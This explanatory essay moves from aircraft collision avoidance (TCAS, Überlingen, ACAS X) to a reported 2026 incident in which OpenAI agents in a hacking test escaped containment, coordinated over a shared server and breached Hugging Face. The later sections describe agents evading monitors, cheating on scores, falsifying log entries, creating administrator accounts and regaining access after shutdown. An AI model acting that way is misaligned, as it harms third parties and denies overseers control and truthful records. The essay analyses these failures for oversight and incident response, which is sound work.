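An aircraft in flight can't pause, so its collision-avoidance system has to choose an action that is safe in combination with the other aircraft's action. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends a radio query to nearby aircraft about once a second, and their transponders reply with altitude and identity. TCAS estimates the time to the closest approach by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two airliners 8.75 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 35 seconds left, which is about when TCAS issues an instruction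 to climb or descend at cruising altitude.

Avoidance manoeuvres that are sensible individually can cancel each other out. If each aircraft takes five seconds to react and then changes altitude at 1,500 feet a minute, it moves 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds before they pass. Two aircraft that began at the same altitude will pass 1,500 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends, but will gain no separation if both climb.

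TCAS prevents this with a short message. The first aircraft to choose a direction sends the other an instruction not to choose the same one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher address reverses its choice. Every transponder has a unique 24-bit address, so the tie can always be broken. The two computers don't need to negotiate, share a goal or predict each other's choices.

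Aircraft collision avoidance depends on the other pilot's compliance. International standards limit the share of collisions that the system may fail to prevent, assuming that the pilot of one's own aircraft follows its advice.

| The other aircraft | Collisions that may remain |
|---|---|
| Has no such system | 18% |
| Has the system, but its pilot doesn't respond | 32% |
| Has the system, and its pilot responds | 4% |

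An aircraft that coordinates and then ignores the result, as in the middle row, is more dangerous than one that never coordinates, because the other aircraft has limited its own options to fit a manoeuvre that doesn't happen.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working collision avoidance systems (TCAS). A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and part of his warning system was off for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after he began giving that instruction, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's crew.

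The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller repeated his instruction to descend because his screen did not show that TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

Germany's accident investigators named two immediate causes. The controller had noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the advice of TCAS. They also found that the rules for whether to follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide, including those who had organised the night shift, and acquitted four others.

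There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were hurt in the sudden manoeuvre that avoided the collision.

The first remedy was a change to international procedures, which from 2003 explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicted it. The second was a software update, version 7.1. TCAS could already reverse its advice during an encounter, but not reliably when two aircraft were climbing or descending together with less than 100 feet between them, as they were at Überlingen. The new version checks whether the other aircraft is doing what the coordination requires and, if it isn't, can reverse the advice to the crew that is complying. By December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident, European rules required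 version 7.1 on all aircraft that must carry TCAS.

Neither remedy helps outside the conditions that TCAS requires. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, after the jet's transponder had stopped transmitting and neither aircraft's system could warn its crew. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. TCAS had warned the airliner's crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds earlier, but it gives no instructions to climb or descend that close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal.

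### Optimising and proving ACAS X

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and revised them over decades, which made each change hard to check against all the others. Its successor, ACAS X, starts from a model of how aircraft move and a list of costs. A near collision costs a great deal, while an alert, a reversal or a demand for a steeper climb costs much less. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost of each instruction in each situation:

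$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $s$ is the situation, such as the aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, $a$ is an instruction, $C$ is its immediate cost, and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows. The results go into a large table. In flight, the system uses its sensors to estimate which situations are likely and gives the instruction with the lowest expected cost. The table doesn't change in flight, so the system cannot learn bad behaviour from an encounter.

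Developers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the table on very large numbers of simulated encounters, drawn from a statistical model of US radar recordings. Dangerous encounters are rare, so they simulated them more often than they occur and corrected for this in the results. ACAS X produced fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS. The size of the improvement depends on the model of the airspace and on the penalties the designer sets, because a lower penalty for alerts improves safety but causes more false alarms. A wrong assumption about how pilots respond would affect both the table and the simulation used to test it.

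Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a different method, formal proof, to identify the situations in which an instruction to climb or descend guarantees separation. They then compared this safe region with the advice in the actual table. In some situations, a development version of ACAS X gave advice outside the safe region. The result was useful because simulation might not have produced those situations, and the developers could examine them before the system entered service.

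The proof holds only if the other aircraft keeps to the assumed kind of path, the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set force, and the sensor readings are correct. It doesn't cover a crew that does the opposite of what the system instructs, as one did at Überlingen, or a fault in the computer.

Proofs also become harder when a learned program replaces the table. For a version of ACAS X meant for drones, researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks with 300 internal units each. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), proved several properties of these networks, such as that a distant intruder does not trigger a strong warning, but some proofs took many hours. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and there is usually no exact specification that it could be proved to meet.

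### Which conditions language-model agents lack

Four conditions helped these measures to work, although neither field had all of them.

| Condition | Exchanges | Aircraft | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few permitted actions | Place, change or cancel an order | A short list of vertical manoeuvres | Anything their tools allow, including writing new programs |
| Common protocol | One set of messages and rules per exchange | The same coordination messages worldwide | Several competing protocols, and often plain language |
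| Mandatory identity | A known broker behind every order | A unique transponder address | Only where an organisation or marketplace requires it |
| Authority able to halt | The exchange, within its own market | None in flight, but a rule on whose instruction prevails | The owner, if one organisation runs all the agents |

The small number of possible actions mattered most in both cases. It let CME pause a market without understanding any trader's program, since stopping new trades was enough. It also let engineers calculate a score for every instruction ACAS X could give. An agent with unrestricted access to a computer has no comparably short list of actions, but a company can check and count each of the agent's payments, deletions and outgoing messages, as an exchange does with orders.

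Within one company, meeting the other three conditions mostly takes money and effort. Knight Capital owned every server involved and knew whose orders they were, but took 45 minutes to stop them because it had neither an enforced limit nor a rule on when to disconnect. Between companies, the problem is more like that of May 2010, when trading paused in one market but continued in those connected to it. If a marketplace for agents suspends trading, its members' agents can keep dealing with each other by email.

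The aviation figures also show that an aircraft is safer facing one without TCAS than one that has it and disobeys. This matters for anyone introducing a coordination protocol gradually. Agents that announce one action and then take another could similarly leave their partners worse off than if they had announced nothing. Before relying on such a protocol, a marketplace should test it with some agents that break their announcements, and give the others a way to notice and change their own actions, as TCAS version 7.1 did for pilots.

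## What the Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows about tracing and stopping agents

Language-model agents are too new to have a record like that of exchanges or airliners, but investigators have examined one failure closely. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, hundreds of agents left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

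Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that evaluate AI safety, wrote it.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

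### Eleven weeks from the first message to the last shutdown

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but in May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another on a server that many of them used to fetch software.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts a note asking others for a missing file | 0 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access | 14 |
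| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not be stopped | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected server offline | 54 |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | 56 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | A second alert; staff begin stopping the runs | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 69 |
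| 23 July | Staff report all workloads on the research model's family shut down | 72 |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model in that family | 78 |

Most of the delay before July came from people who had some of the facts and did not act on them. Staff saw the notes 32 days before the first alert. The alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and the responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board. OpenAI took the server offline eight days later, after heavy traffic from the agents had made it fail.

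Stopping the June run would probably not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it started on or after 7 July. The decision to resume that day mattered more. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. They had repaired a server without learning why agents kept attacking it. The test of the earliest correctable error places the fault further back, on 27 June or even in late May, when someone could have passed that information on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

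The first containment lasted about a day after the agents started running again. Wijk and colleagues date the first of the new runs they studied to about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents posting messages on the rebuilt server at 16:01 on 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the message board, so erasing the old messages did not remove any habits the model may have learned from the board.

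OpenAI's monitors never detected the attack on Hugging Face. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its part in the intrusion.

Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 that day, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. This delay was far shorter than the eight days, but during it agents gained administrator rights on more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

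### Agents that stopped without an order

Most of the attacking agents were no longer running when Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they think an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Nobody has shown that anyone intended this, so it should not be counted as a successful stop.

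Some of the agents' work also remained after they had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems and used it to regain high-level access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages. A recursive shutdown would have left the material, accounts and message sections in place. It would also have missed most of the agents, because they had started separately and found one another later, so they had no common orchestrator to pass down the order.

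A checkpoint was found still running on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that everything in its family of models was shut down. OpenAI says the checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. A complete list of running models would have included it.

### How two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the shared server, so log entries under that credential didn't show which workload had made a request. The credential also let agents that were supposed to be separate read and write in the same place. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

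Hugging Face had a detailed record of the incident but could not tell from it who was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. But the agents had entered with other people's credentials, so the records showed those people's accounts rather than OpenAI's.

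On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. During its own investigation, it had also come across the outside account and the network name of OpenAI's server.

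Together these matches make a strong case. Two companies could both hold a leaked credential by coincidence, since people sometimes publish credentials by mistake, but the storage account and the server name are much harder to explain that way. The match came four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and only because OpenAI happened to be investigating something else. Each company needed the other's records to complete the link, and nobody had set up a way to compare them in advance. The signed logs and shared identity schemes that Reid and colleagues propose would have sped up the comparison, but only for actions the agents took under their own identities.

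### What 1,300 transcripts could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files when reassembled.

To find out whether the transcripts covered the right agents, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can estimate that share only to within a few percentage points, but it is good evidence that no large group of agents was missing. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the times of individual actions and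 checked the method against 20 known exact times.

The investigators could establish much of who did what from these records. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent started the main board and later passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. Another agent found the working credentials on 10 July and the first way to extract data the next morning. After a second agent reproduced and posted the result, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

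Naming the founder of the board as the cause would be misleading, because the agents would probably have gathered on another board without the founder. Other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier, and the founder didn't know about it. Wijk and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale, when two agents separately came up with the idea of personal mailboxes. Removing one agent would have changed little where several were ready to take the same step.

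The conditions in which the agents worked explain more. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. They were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. The other 700 tasks accounted for 7%, so an unsolved task was

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. These are associations, and hard tasks differ from easy ones in several ways, but OpenAI could have acted on the first of them in advance. The benchmark's own creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

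The transcripts were not fully reliable. About 7% contained small falsified entries, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed larger ones. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither group reconciles them.

### Limits on the investigators

OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first messages in May, the agents' later activity on OpenAI's systems, and the company's response. The investigators also agreed not to assess the safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Everything publicly known about the advice of 27 June and the decision to resume on 7 July therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge both.

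Wijk and colleagues also couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample would have made participation look more common than it was. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some figures as trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues say the account omits nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

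The investigators disclose their own incentives. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, worth roughly \$400,000, and it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators write that they knew a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

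The most serious difficulty for Wijk and colleagues was the amount of text. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so three people could read only a small part themselves. They left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers found no deliberate lying but aren't confident that they would have noticed it. The dates and message counts are the most certain results because they can be checked with simple searches and samples, while the agents' motives are much less certain.

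### Whether the attack was emergent

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its later review found that, in rare cases during training, agents had improvised communication channels when the official collaboration tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, increased sharply. Cheating also increased. On this evidence, the agents had already learned most of the habits that led to the incident before the July test began.

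The scoring may have encouraged them further. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays an article in *Fortune*, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two colleagues found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 point, that cheating succeeds with probability $p$, and that being caught costs $c$ points more than an honest failure. An agent that cares only about its score gains by cheating when

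$$p>(1-p)\,c.$$

If the penalty $c$ is zero, cheating is worth trying whenever it has any chance of success. A penalty of just over 0.11 points would remove the advantage if cheating works one time in ten.

This explains why a single agent would cheat, but it leaves out much of what the group did. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others, so they were not simply maximising their own scores. Wijk and colleagues had 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack classified. An interest in how the test was scored appeared in 97 cases, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help the group in 21. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully.

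Cheating was not emergent under the definition used here, because single agents did it. One had already tried to get around its restrictions on 8 May, before the first message. The coordinated attack fits that definition much better. It depended on credentials that one agent found and hundreds used, and on a division of labour that no person had planned, in which some agents took charge and assigned parts of the attack to others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

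To settle this, someone would need to rerun the test with the same models but no way for the agents to reach one another, and nobody has published such a comparison. Until then, the incident looks like a more dangerous version of the AI Village's contact list, where individual agents had a fault and interaction made it much worse. OpenAI's training does not change that classification, but it makes the attack easier to call a design risk, because OpenAI chose the training, tasks, scoring and shared server and could have changed any of them.

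### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the incident. This combines several claims, which have different amounts of support.

The first concerns classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI reports that they would have marked the agents' output in this test as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this but think it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the ExploitGym test requires hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking would also flag an honest attempt at it. Such a classifier could have prevented the incident by blocking the test, but staff could not have used it to identify which runs had gone out of bounds.

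The second concerns instructions. In preliminary experiments, agents with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product attacked out-of-bounds systems less than one hundredth as often as agents with the plainer research set-up. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall that far, so this may be the best case. A hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attackers to about seven, who might never have found one another and could have done far less together. Still, a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in.

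The third concerns a reviewing model that checks certain actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI tested it on some of the recorded runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is the most relevant evidence of the three, but OpenAI chose the runs after it knew what had happened and did not report a false-alarm rate. The agents in those runs also had no reviewer to work around.

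Later findings weaken the claim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

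The claim also covers only detection. OpenAI similarly says that a new monitor that reads agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But a tool had already alerted the company two weeks before the breach, and staff had identified the message board, so another alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents.

### Remedies, and a second pause

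OpenAI's August plan addresses that weakness. Its target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. They would therefore need a reason to let a run continue, whereas the run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If staff met both targets, a pause would come within about an hour of detection. The 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded over five days average about 150 an hour, so an hour still leaves room for harm, but much less than the eight days that followed the June alert.

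The rest of the plan covers stricter isolation, broader monitoring, training against the habits the review found, and clear rules on who may pause or end a run. OpenAI was also building tools to halt all runs of a given type at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers an alert.

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that no software stopped the run, which continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, detection had improved greatly since July, but stopping the run took at least twice as long as the August targets allow.

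OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months. The decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to Condon. The Straits Times instead links the pause to the September escape. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which would put the start on 20 September, five days before the disclosure. OpenAI may have halted some work at once and announced the wider pause later.

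During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and informed the makers of the affected software. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation.

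The exercise is good evidence that the pause was worthwhile, since the agents found weaknesses in defences that OpenAI had already strengthened. It is weaker evidence that the new defences will hold. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that take more effort may exist.

A second team searching independently could help estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose each team finds 20 weaknesses, and 10 of them are found by both. If every weakness is equally easy to find, the total is about $20\times20/10=40$. Together the teams have found 30 different ones, so about 10 remain. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes this estimate too low. OpenAI could also publish the results of stop drills, including the time from each alert until the last agent stopped, because the August plan depends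 on that figure more than any other.

### One incident and no failure rate

The incident shows that a large group of agents can carry out an attack that nobody ordered, and that a well-resourced company can take weeks to stop them. It doesn't show how often this happens, which depends on how many comparable runs passed without trouble.

Wijk and colleagues come closest to giving such a number, saying that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means between 20,000 and 90,000, the 700 attackers were between 0.8% and 3.5% of them. But these percentages don't give the probability that an agent will attack someone, because most of the 700 joined after others had found a way in, so their decisions were not independent. Treating the whole experiment as one failed run is more accurate. One failure in ten such experiments would be much more alarming than one in 10,000,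 but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say how many were run.

Counts of incidents have the same defect and also depend on who is counting. California alleges that by November OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. These figures measure different things, since one incident can affect several organisations. They also grew as OpenAI searched its old records, so a rising count may reflect a better search rather than worse agents.

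Even a complete count from OpenAI's research would be a poor guide to the agents that companies deploy, because the July agents worked on hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards and sometimes for days at a time. OpenAI's comparison with its production set-up gives only a ratio. A hundredfold reduction leaves 200 agents in a million attacking systems outside their task if 2% do so in the research set-up, but 5,000 in a million if 50% do. To judge whether an agent is safe enough to use, a customer needs the actual rate for tasks like their own.

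Exchanges can calculate such rates because they record every order, including the vast majority that cause no trouble. AI companies hold similar records. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the incident, and it charts how often agents probed forbidden systems as training went on. It could publish the number of runs it searched, the number that failed, its definition of failure and the share of known failures that its search detects. Companies that run agents for customers could report the same figures per 100,000 tasks, with separate rates for agents that work alone and agents that can reach one another.
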